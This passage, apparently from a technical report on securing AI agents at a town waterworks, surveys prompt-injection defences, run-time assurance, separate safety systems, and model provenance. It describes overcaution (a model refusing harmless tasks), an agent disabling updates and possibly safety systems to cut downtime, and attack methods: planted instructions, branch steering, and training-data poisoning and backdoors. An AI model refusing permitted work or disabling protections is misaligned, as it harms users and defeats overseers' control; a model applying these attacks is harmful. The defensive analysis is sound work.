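| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

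CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks that had worked without it, and the two strongest models generally lost less usefulness than the others. Fable 5's office scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps after mistaking them for attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

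Most of the lost tasks failed because the program was written in full before any data arrived. In several industrial tasks, an agent could not find readings for the requested machine or period and returned readings for a similar one, and the program continued with the wrong data. At the waterworks, an agent could return last week's chlorine readings instead of today's, even with no attacker involved.

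These tests used CaMeL without any policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without policies. Turning the policies on cut completed attempts from 32 of 48 to 18 for one model and from 34 to 18 for the other. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks had succeeded without them. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another defence based on labels. Turning on its label checks stopped the four attacks that had still succeeded in 949 runs, but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

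Policies seem to add too little protection in these figures to justify their drawbacks, largely because separating planning from reading had already blocked most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Chlorine dosing is a harder case because the harmful act is a proposal with the wrong number. The program is meant to submit proposals, so only a policy, among CaMeL's protections, could stop a harmful one.

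CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, against 6.3 with no defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 and 105 seconds on two models that took 11 and 14 seconds undefended. Both papers promote rival defences, but their figures are roughly similar. A delay of two or three minutes hardly matters for a delivery due on Thursday. CaMeL also took in about ten times as much text on one model, which adds to the cost.

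### Labels that spread too far or get lost

If an agent with a memory reads one untrusted email in the morning, a cautious system has to label everything the agent produces for the rest of the day as possibly influenced by that email. Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in teams of agents on thousands of artificial tasks, without running real language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data can spread in the same way.

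Dividing the work among more agents and giving only a few of them the sensitive tools slowed the spread of labels. Linking agents directly also helped, because an agent that relays labelled information picks up the label itself. But a larger team can have many more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so at some point a person or a rule has to approve a labelled value. The waterworks could use one agent for email and another for sensor history, so that a strange email would not delay an alert about a leak.

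However, splitting the work among agents creates another point at which labels can be lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent included the retrieved text in its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

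All the attacks in the table that still succeeded against CaMeL worked this way. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. It reduced successful attacks to zero for all five models, but the share of office tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

Labels can also go missing inside a single program. Suppose a program records the delivery as normal, then changes the record to weak only if the supplier's email mentions a low strength. If the email leaves this out, the program skips the change and CaMeL's interpreter still labels the record as trusted, even though the sender determined its value by omitting the low strength. Garby and colleagues found this gap, and also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could remove the value's label.

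LLMbda is a small programming language whose label tracking has been proved sound with Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. Randori, an agent built with LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 banking attempts on GPT-5.2 with its label checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. This was partly because Randori's programs can explicitly endorse a particular untrusted value, which lets that value through the checks. The soundness guarantee covers programs that endorse nothing, and it still depends on a developer labelling the sources correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

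### False content and the need for policies

An attacker who cannot add a step to a program may still choose among the steps already there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, because the program had to plan in advance for everything that might appear on the screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could still send the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan legitimately included closing cookie notices.

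The town's program might properly raise the dose for a weak delivery and lower it for a strong one. An attacker who forged an email would then control which it does. The researchers call this branch steering, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise found that trusted planning alone does not prevent it.

Randori's only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs had a similar cause. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues think no defence that tracks only where information came from can stop such attacks, and CaMeL's developers had also excluded this case from what their system was meant to prevent. The software can refuse every payment based on a file, including genuine ones, or someone can check that the file's contents are correct. A digital signature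 on the supplier's email would help detect a forgery, but it would not show whether the supplier had made a mistake.

Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out of their tests partly because any selection would have been arbitrary. To write a good policy for the waterworks, someone must know that the dose depends on the strength, which tool inputs could cause harm and which sources the staff can vouch for. The utility's engineer knows the chemistry and the agent's supplier knows the tools, so neither can write a good policy alone.

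SPIDES, a defence for agents that use a web browser, also depends on the operators of trusted websites, who must label which parts of their pages come from other people. In a test network of 28 websites, it blocked all 56 attacks, and agents using it completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. If the town's agent ordered chlorine through the supplier's website, the supplier would have to add those labels.

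CaMeL's own policies examine one tool call at a time, so they handle rules about the order of events poorly. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for any that breaks a rule, such as one requiring a security team's approval before a computer is isolated. If it finds one, the model can repair the program before any tool has run. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen faults that CaMeL was likely to miss. The waterworks could use the same method to require an employee's drum reading on every path that leads to a dose proposal.

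A waterworks has one advantage over the simulated offices in these benchmarks because its dosing job hardly changes from one delivery to the next. An engineer could write and test the four-line program once, instead of having a model write a new one for each request. The quarantined model would be needed only to find a number in an email, and the most important policy would apply to that number.

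## Bounding physical actions with controls outside the AI

A plant can check what a command would do to its equipment without knowing who or what produced the command. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor watches a controller that hasn't been proved safe, and a backup takes over before that controller can cause damage. The monitor checks only the physical result, so it works the same way whether forged inputs have misled the AI, the AI has exceeded its authority or its software has a bug.

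### The Simplex architecture

The method grew out of work on keeping industrial computers dependable while their software changed (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). Lui Sha then set out the underlying principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, a system can switch between a high-performance controller and a trusted one, keeping the trusted controller's safety while gaining the other's features. Foo, in a set of slides with the same title as Sha's paper, adds that spending a budget on several different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, and that a simple, reliable core that looks after the critical functions matters more.

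One of Sha's examples is a program that sorts a list. It is hard to prove that a fast, intricate sorting program never fails, but easy to check whether its output is in order. If it isn't, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead.

A waterworks can't discard a bad result and start again, so its monitor has to act on a prediction. In the Simplex architecture, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a verified monitor and switch stand between the unverified controller and the plant, with a verified backup controller ready to take over. An aircraft system called Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground, works on this pattern. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule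 as a formula, which in words is:

```
command sent to the plant =
    the advanced controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
    the backup controller's command, otherwise
```

The difficult part is defining the safe set. A tank one centimetre from overflowing, with pumps filling it at full power, is still within its limit, but no backup can stop the overflow in time. The safe set must therefore contain only states from which the backup can still recover.

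### When the backup must take over

Suppose the town utility buys a learned controller that runs the main pumps and fills the hilltop tank while electricity is cheap. The tank has an area of 50 square metres and overflows at a depth of 5 metres. The pumps deliver at most 0.10 cubic metres a second. Every five minutes, the monitor reads the level and decides whether the AI keeps control until the next reading. The backup is a short PLC program that stops the pumps and closes the inlet valve, which takes two minutes.

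In the worst case, the AI turns the pumps to full just after a reading, while nobody in town is drawing water. The pumps then run for five minutes before the monitor checks again, and for up to two more before the flow stops.

```
water added:      7 minutes × 60 seconds × 0.10 m³ per second = 42 m³
rise in level:    42 m³ ÷ 50 m² = 0.84 m
take-over level:  5.00 m − 0.84 m = 4.16 m
```

The backup must therefore take over at any reading of 4.16 metres or more. After a reading of 4.15 metres, the AI stays in control, and the level can rise to 4.75 metres by the next reading and 4.99 metres by the time the flow stops.

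This calculation uses the pumps' maximum output, so it holds regardless of the AI's design or goals, even if an attacker has replaced the model. It does depend on the equipment staying the same and the gauge being accurate.

A gauge that reads one metre low defeats the rule. When the water is at 4.16 metres, the monitor receives a reading of 3.16 and leaves the AI in control. The tank overflows at a reading of 4.00 metres, below the 4.16 at which the backup would take over. A worn sensor can cause this, and so can an attacker who alters the reading without touching the AI. Comparing the gauge with other evidence may expose the error. Otherwise the utility has to lower the take-over level by the largest error it thinks possible.

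| Variation on the tank | Possible rise after a reading | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.84 m | 4.16 m |
| Monitor reads the level every minute | 0.36 m | 4.64 m |
| New pumps deliver 0.15 m³ a second | 1.26 m | 3.74 m |
| Gauge may read up to 1 m low | 0.84 m, plus 1 m of error | 3.16 m |

Allowing for the bad gauge reduces the storage the AI can use by 50 cubic metres. Taking readings more often sacrifices less storage, because it shortens the time in which the AI can act unobserved. The row for new pumps shows an easy mistake to make. If a contractor fits stronger pumps and nobody tells the person who calculated the threshold, the old figure of 4.16 metres no longer protects the tank.

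The utility also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regained control at 4.15 metres, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes and wear out the pumps. The utility could instead wait until the level has fallen to 3.5 metres, for example. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, counts a rule for returning control among the requirements for safe switching. An almost empty tank needs its own limit, where the safe action is to start the pumps. A backup that can only stop them would make a water shortage worse.

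### Safety filters for learned controllers

A Simplex switch replaces the AI's command completely. A safety filter can instead change the command just enough to make it safe. At 4.5 metres, the switch would stop the pumps. A filter could let them run at just under 0.06 cubic metres a second, because seven minutes at that rate would not raise the level past 5 metres. This assumes the pumps slow down as soon as the filter sends the lower rate. If they might stay at full power, the utility should keep the 4.16-metre rule.

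Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the plant is safe and falls to zero at the safety limit. For the tank, the value could be the distance from the water to the 5-metre limit. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the AI's, and the closer the water is to the limit, the more slowly the filter lets it rise. *Physical AI* warns that a guarantee derived for continuous control does not automatically hold when readings are periodic or commands arrive late. A filter designed as if it could react instantly might therefore fail on a tank whose level is read every five minutes.

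One tank is simple enough to calculate by hand, but a network of tanks, pumps and valves is not. A standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, divides the possible states into a grid and finds those from which the system can stay safe. With 100 levels for each tank, one tank needs 100 grid points and six linked tanks need a trillion. Researchers have therefore begun to train neural networks to estimate these safe states. The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such a network to look one step ahead, and either passes the proposed action or substitutes a fixed backup. The verification covers a neural approximation of how the system behaves under that backup, so its value for a real plant depends on how accurate the approximation is.

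Another approach does not require proof in advance that the backup is safe. Before accepting a command, the monitor computes the path the backup would take next. If that path is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the command through. If not, the system follows the last safe path stored. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks at run time can replace the advance proof. In its case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The approach suits plants whose only good backup is itself complicated, but the plant then depends on the model that predicts the backup's path.

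Filters can also restrict a controller more than necessary. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, observe that this often happens when a filter with fixed settings is added after training. They train the controller and the settings together and build the limits into the controller's output. In simulation, the controller stayed within the limits with less computation. The drawback for a waterworks at risk of attack is that an intruder who replaced the controller would also remove the limits, whereas a separate filter would stay in place.

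*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for the range of states the plant might be in, given noisy or manipulated measurements, instead of trusting a single figure. This refines the approach of lowering the tank's threshold, and it also needs a realistic limit on how wrong the sensor can be. If the filter allows for an error of 20 centimetres, an attacker who shifts the reading by a metre can still defeat it.

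Safety claims in this field vary a good deal in strength. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes formal proofs about a simplified model, guarantees that hold for disturbances up to a stated size, and good results on real hardware. It argues against calling all three "safe". A buyer could ask a supplier which of these supports a product's safety claim, and what happens when the filter finds no safe command to send.

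Several protected controllers may also interfere with one another. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that safety depends on their interactions as well as on each decision. For example, if two neighbouring tanks each have a backup rule that diverts surplus water to the other, the rules work as long as one tank has room but fail when both are full.

### Safety systems separate from the AI

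So far, the tank's monitor has relied on the same gauge as the AI. *Towards Safe World Models* calls this a common-cause failure, in which one corrupted source misleads both the planner and the filter that should catch the planner's mistakes. A safety instrumented system avoids this by having its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process.

For the tank, this could be as simple as a float switch at 4.7 metres, wired directly to the pumps' power supply. If the gauge reads a metre low, the float still rises with the water. At full inflow, the water takes 150 seconds to rise from the switch to the rim, which is enough time for a two-minute shutdown. Unlike the Simplex backup, the switch is not designed to keep the plant running. An operator has to find out what went wrong before restarting the pumps, and a faulty switch could leave the town short of water.

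Separation also requires that the AI have no connection through which it could change the trip point or switch off the protection. An AI told to reduce downtime might otherwise treat the safety system as a cause of downtime and disable it, much as the agent in the earlier example disabled updates because they forced restarts. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists bypassed safety processes among the main risks of bringing AI into a plant. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum discuss another advantage of separation in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Engineers can examine a small system that does one job far more thoroughly than a large one that also optimises electricity costs.

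The agencies' advice against letting LLMs make safety decisions therefore applies most directly to the monitor, the backup and the safety system. AI systems can invent facts, may respond too slowly for a control process and may not meet the standards for safety certification. The agencies do not object to automation itself, and they even count some safety instrumented systems as a form of AI that does not learn from data. A second language model that reviews the first one's commands could catch some mistakes, but a forged email that misleads one model may mislead the other, and nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify a comparison with 4.16 metres.

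An LLM could still propose pump settings for a person to approve and a conventional monitor to check. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in.

Attackers can target a separate safety system, as they did in Saudi Arabia in 2017. They used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies as Petro Rabigh. According to the FBI, they used it in June and again in August. The US government has attributed Triton to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. E&E News reports that a safety unit took part of the plant offline in June, and that the manufacturer's specialists came to examine what looked like a malfunction.

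Triton worked on only one model of controller running certain versions of its firmware, so the attackers could not simply reuse it elsewhere. But Triton undermines the assumption that the last layer will be intact when the others fail. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together does not account for an attacker who works on several at once. Triton also gives staff a reason to investigate an unexplained shutdown as a possible attack.

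Some of the remedies are physical. The affected controllers can be reprogrammed only when a key switch is in a certain position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to lock the key away and set an alarm for whenever the switch is in that position. It also advised against connecting a laptop used on any other network to the safety network until staff have made sure it is clean. The town's float switch has no program to alter, so an intruder would have to climb to the tank to disable it.

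### Google's AI-controlled cooling

Google's data centres provide an early example of a learned controller running large equipment within limits set outside the AI. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced that controller's predecessor. Gao later explained in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, that the 40% reduction came from a pilot at a couple of data centres, where staff reviewed the AI's recommendations and applied them by hand. The staff grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for the next instruction, and Google decided to let the AI control the cooling directly.

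*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based system for controlling data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the data centre.

Google listed eight safeguards for its data centre AI. The AI discarded any action it was not confident about. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checked them again against its own limits. The cloud system and the equipment stayed in constant communication, and Google monitored for violations. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically and gradually moved to a neutral state. The older rule-based controls remained available, and operators could override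 the AI or leave AI mode at any time.

Compared with the period before AI control, cooling efficiency was 12% better at first and about 30% better after nine months. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings. These are Google's own figures, and a comparison with the past cannot fully separate the AI's effect from other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but do not report how often the safeguards intervened, so their account is better evidence of the savings than of the system's safety.

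The design also conflicts with the one-way data transfer that the agencies now prefer, because it sent commands from the cloud into the plant. The local check would restrict an intruder in the cloud system, but only where someone had set a limit.

Setting those limits was hard when the method moved to other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report testing a version with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the conventional controller, which the team had tuned beforehand.

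The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as temperatures. The software could guarantee the limits on actions because it excluded any command outside them. For the limits on readings, the AI used a learned model to predict each command's effect, and rejected the command if the predicted reading, plus an allowance for uncertainty, crossed a limit. A wrong prediction could still let through a command that would break a limit. The building's management system then ran its own safety checks on the AI's commands and could change them.

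Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but struggled to list them all in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. Temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. A waterworks would have to solve the same problems before its monitor could protect anything more complicated than a water level.

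It is unclear how widely Google uses AI-controlled cooling today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as running across Google's worldwide fleet with a 40% saving, but that figure matches the saving from the pilot, in which people applied the AI's recommendations by hand. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, by Google's Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), discusses efficient data centres and cooling without mentioning AI control. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for large industrial facilities.

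### Falling back to conventional or manual control

Operators need to prepare for a return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners advise them to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they switch, and to write the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI into their emergency plans. They also suggest that purchase contracts specify when AI features can be turned off and give the operator control over doing so. Without such a term, a utility might find that its new pumps don't run properly with the AI disabled.

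Conventional automation is the better fallback when time is short. If the tank's backup were an employee who needed 30 minutes to reach the site, the pumps could run for 35 minutes after a reading and raise the level by 4.2 metres, so the employee would have to set out whenever the tank held more than 0.8 metres of water. Manual control is more useful in a long outage, once automatic equipment has made the plant safe.

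Manual control also requires people who still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. They don't estimate how quickly this happens. At the town utility, the operator who used to decide how long to run the pumps based on the weather and the time of day may retire, and the successor may only ever have watched the AI do it. The emergency plan would then still rely on manual control that nobody on the night shift could carry out.

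The agencies recommend training and clear written procedures. They also value human involvement in routine decisions because it keeps people in practice. Regular use also helps keep the conventional controls up to date, since rules that nobody has run for two years may have been written for pumps that the utility has since replaced. Luo and colleagues alternated controllers to compare them fairly, and a utility could do the same to test its fallback.

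A day on conventional automation does not maintain manual skills, however, so staff need separate practice with that automation off. The utility could hold the exercise on a quiet weekday, with the tank half full and the float switch still connected, so that a mistake would do little harm.

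## Establishing where data and models come from

Limits on pumps and valves apply whichever model is running. Within those limits, an AI system's advice depends on its training data, so the utility needs to know where that data came from and that the model running is the one it chose. Signed records of origin can provide part of this information.

### From pump readings to a working model

Suppose the town utility wants early warning of pump failures. It has two years of motor current, vibration and flow readings, along with repair dates, and hires a contractor to train a small model on them. The most detailed official advice for such a project is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

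The utility's engineer exports the readings from the historian to a file and calculates its hash, a short code that a standard formula derives from the entire contents. Changing a single reading changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. But a forger who can replace the file in transit can also replace a hash sent with it. The engineer therefore adds a digital signature, which the engineer's computer creates by combining the hash with a private key that only the engineer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce it. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, vouches that the public key is the engineer's.

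The contractor checks the signature and hash on arrival. NSA and its partners advise discarding downloaded data that fails a hash check, so the contractor would delete a bad copy and ask for another. The contractor's analyst then removes three days on which the pumps were running for a test. Under the guidance, such a change becomes a new entry and leaves the old one in place, and the person who made the change signs it. The entries build up in a ledger that people can add to but not edit:

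```
file               hash      made from   change                    signed by
pump_readings      9f2c…41   historian   export of two years       utility engineer
pump_readings_v2   07be…d8   9f2c…41     removed three test days   contractor's analyst
pump_model_v1      c35a…90   07be…d8     trained model             contractor
```

Before each training run, the contractor verifies the certificate of the database that holds these entries. If the check fails, under the guidance the contractor should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. CISA and its partners add that a plant's operator should know where its training data is stored and who can change it, even when a supplier holds the copy.

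The last row is the model file. The utility has to check the contractor's signature before anyone opens or installs the file, because some model formats can contain code that runs as soon as software loads them. If the check fails, the utility can keep to its old maintenance schedule and phone the contractor on a number it already has.

If the model later misses a failing pump, staff can use the ledger to trace the model back to its data and see who removed which days. As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners say that a gradual loss of accuracy suggests plant conditions have drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt loss suggests an attack. An attacker could avoid causing an abrupt loss by making small changes over several months.

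All of these checks depend on the private keys. Someone who steals the contractor's key can sign a malicious model, and it will pass.

### How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker could poison the pump data by labeling the readings before each past failure as normal, so that the model learns to give no warning when a bearing wears out. The signatures would expose changes made after the export, but not changes an intruder had made in the historian beforehand. The language model behind the town's agent is harder to protect, because its developer probably trained it on a vast number of unsigned web pages.

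Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. NSA and its partners report that, for one such dataset, an attacker could buy enough control for effective poisoning for $60. Publishing a hash of each original item solves that problem, but it does not help with ordinary crawled pages, which change all the time and have no trusted original to compare with.

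In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random fragments of words. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

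250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, though 100 were too few. The number did not rise with model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

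Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the hidden behaviour because they could measure it without further training, but it is a narrow test. At a waterworks, gibberish would be a nuisance that staff noticed immediately. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the hidden behaviour was switching to German or, in a later stage of training, complying with harmful requests. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

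Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an AI agent run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents resembled texts such as manuals and forum answers, and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. All later training was clean. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It almost never did so without the trigger, and it did about as well as a clean model on ordinary tasks, so a buyer would probably not have found the backdoor in acceptance testing.

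However, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a rare string of symbols), the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. On this evidence, the figure of 250 does not apply to backdoors that make an agent act. The success rate rose with model size, but the largest of these models is far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

It is feasible for an attacker to get documents into a model's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up there, using a simulation to avoid spamming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training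 data. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting software could do.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that protesters run to waste the time of AI companies' crawlers or feed them false material. They found 564 documents produced by these tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. About two-thirds of the code samples from one tool contained errors such as invented facts or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filter, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filter checks the form of the code and does not test whether it is correct.

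Findings differ on whether later training removes the damage. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that it faded after clean instruction training, especially in their larger models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted one stage earlier. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all the later training stages. A utility therefore can't assume that a finished model is clean, and it has no way to inspect the training data.

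The town can follow the advice of NSA and its partners and ask the developer to formally certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. That certification would not cover compromised material that nobody has detected. Hu and colleagues think it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, keep its permissions tight and have a person confirm risky steps. If the town's agent has no tool for running commands, this particular backdoor cannot do anything.

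### What a signature on a model covers

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the publisher lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the list. If any listed file is altered, verification fails. Publishers can sign with their own key or through a service called Sigstore. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher using Sigstore logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, so anyone can see who signed a file, though not which download site supplied a particular copy.

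*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Some large publishers now sign their models routinely, and NVIDIA says in *Model Signature Verification* that it signs every model in its catalogue. Customers have been slower to check signatures. NVIDIA's software for running models compares hashes automatically, which catches a damaged download, but the customer has to verify the signature in a separate step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise describes signature enforcement at download as still manual. A small utility's contract could require the agent's supplier to verify the signature at every update and refuse to install a model that fails.

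The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Many publishers sign only the weights, the file of parameters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the unsigned files that accompany the weights, such as the template that software applies to each request. Signing the complete release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack.

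Compressing a model so that it fits on an ordinary computer creates another gap. The developer signs the original, but a third party often makes the compressed version that people download. The third party can sign that version too, but the signature only identifies who made it and does not prove that it is a faithful copy. Others can prove this independently only by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded enough information to do this. For four repositories, the published information reproduced none of the main compressed files, but adding just two more settings reproduced seven out of eight exactly.

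A utility or its supplier can avoid the problem by doing the compression itself, starting from the signed original. This would not help if the original were malicious, because the compression would be done faithfully and every hash would match.

### Component lists

A model also needs ordinary software to load and run it. The publisher of each component signs it, and the installation program should reject any component whose signature fails verification. A utility needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every software component in a product, so that staff can look up which products are affected when someone discovers a flaw in a component. CISA and its partners tell plant operators to request these lists from equipment makers and to ask where the AI models in a product come from and where they run.

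Governments are still working out what the lists should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general requirements in July. Two months earlier, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published voluntary extra entries for AI, including the model's producer, the models it descends from, its datasets and the hash of the model file. The town could use that hash to confirm that a list describes the file it has.

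Such a list would be incomplete for most public models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the lists named any dataset. The score counts only whether an entry exists, so false entries raise it as much as true ones. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif objects that two common list formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic proof. Sharif proposes that each stage produce a signed statement referring to the previous stage, much like the ledger for the pump model, with the chain extending to every answer the model gives.

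Few energy companies seem to have such a chain. Perfettibile reports in *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* that only 18% of energy organisations can trace where their training data came from, and 27% encrypt it. Perfettibile is a manager at Kiteworks, a data-security company, and takes these figures from a Kiteworks report without giving the sample size, so they are weak evidence for the exact share. A low share is plausible, however, because a company that uses a public model often has no named dataset to trace.

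### Retrieved documents and live commands

The town's agent also looks things up while it works, in sources such as pump manuals and the utility's own dosing procedures. A false document in these sources can affect the agent's next answer even if the model was never trained on it. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that corrupted an agent's memory or document store, although the attacker needed a way to write to it. The defence resembles the one for training data. The manufacturer signs the manual, the chief operator signs the procedure, and the search software checks the signature when it adds a document to the collection and again when the agent retrieves it. If a check fails, the software should withhold the document and alert the person responsible for it. Staff also have to withdraw old versions, because an outdated dosing procedure from 2019 still has a valid signature.

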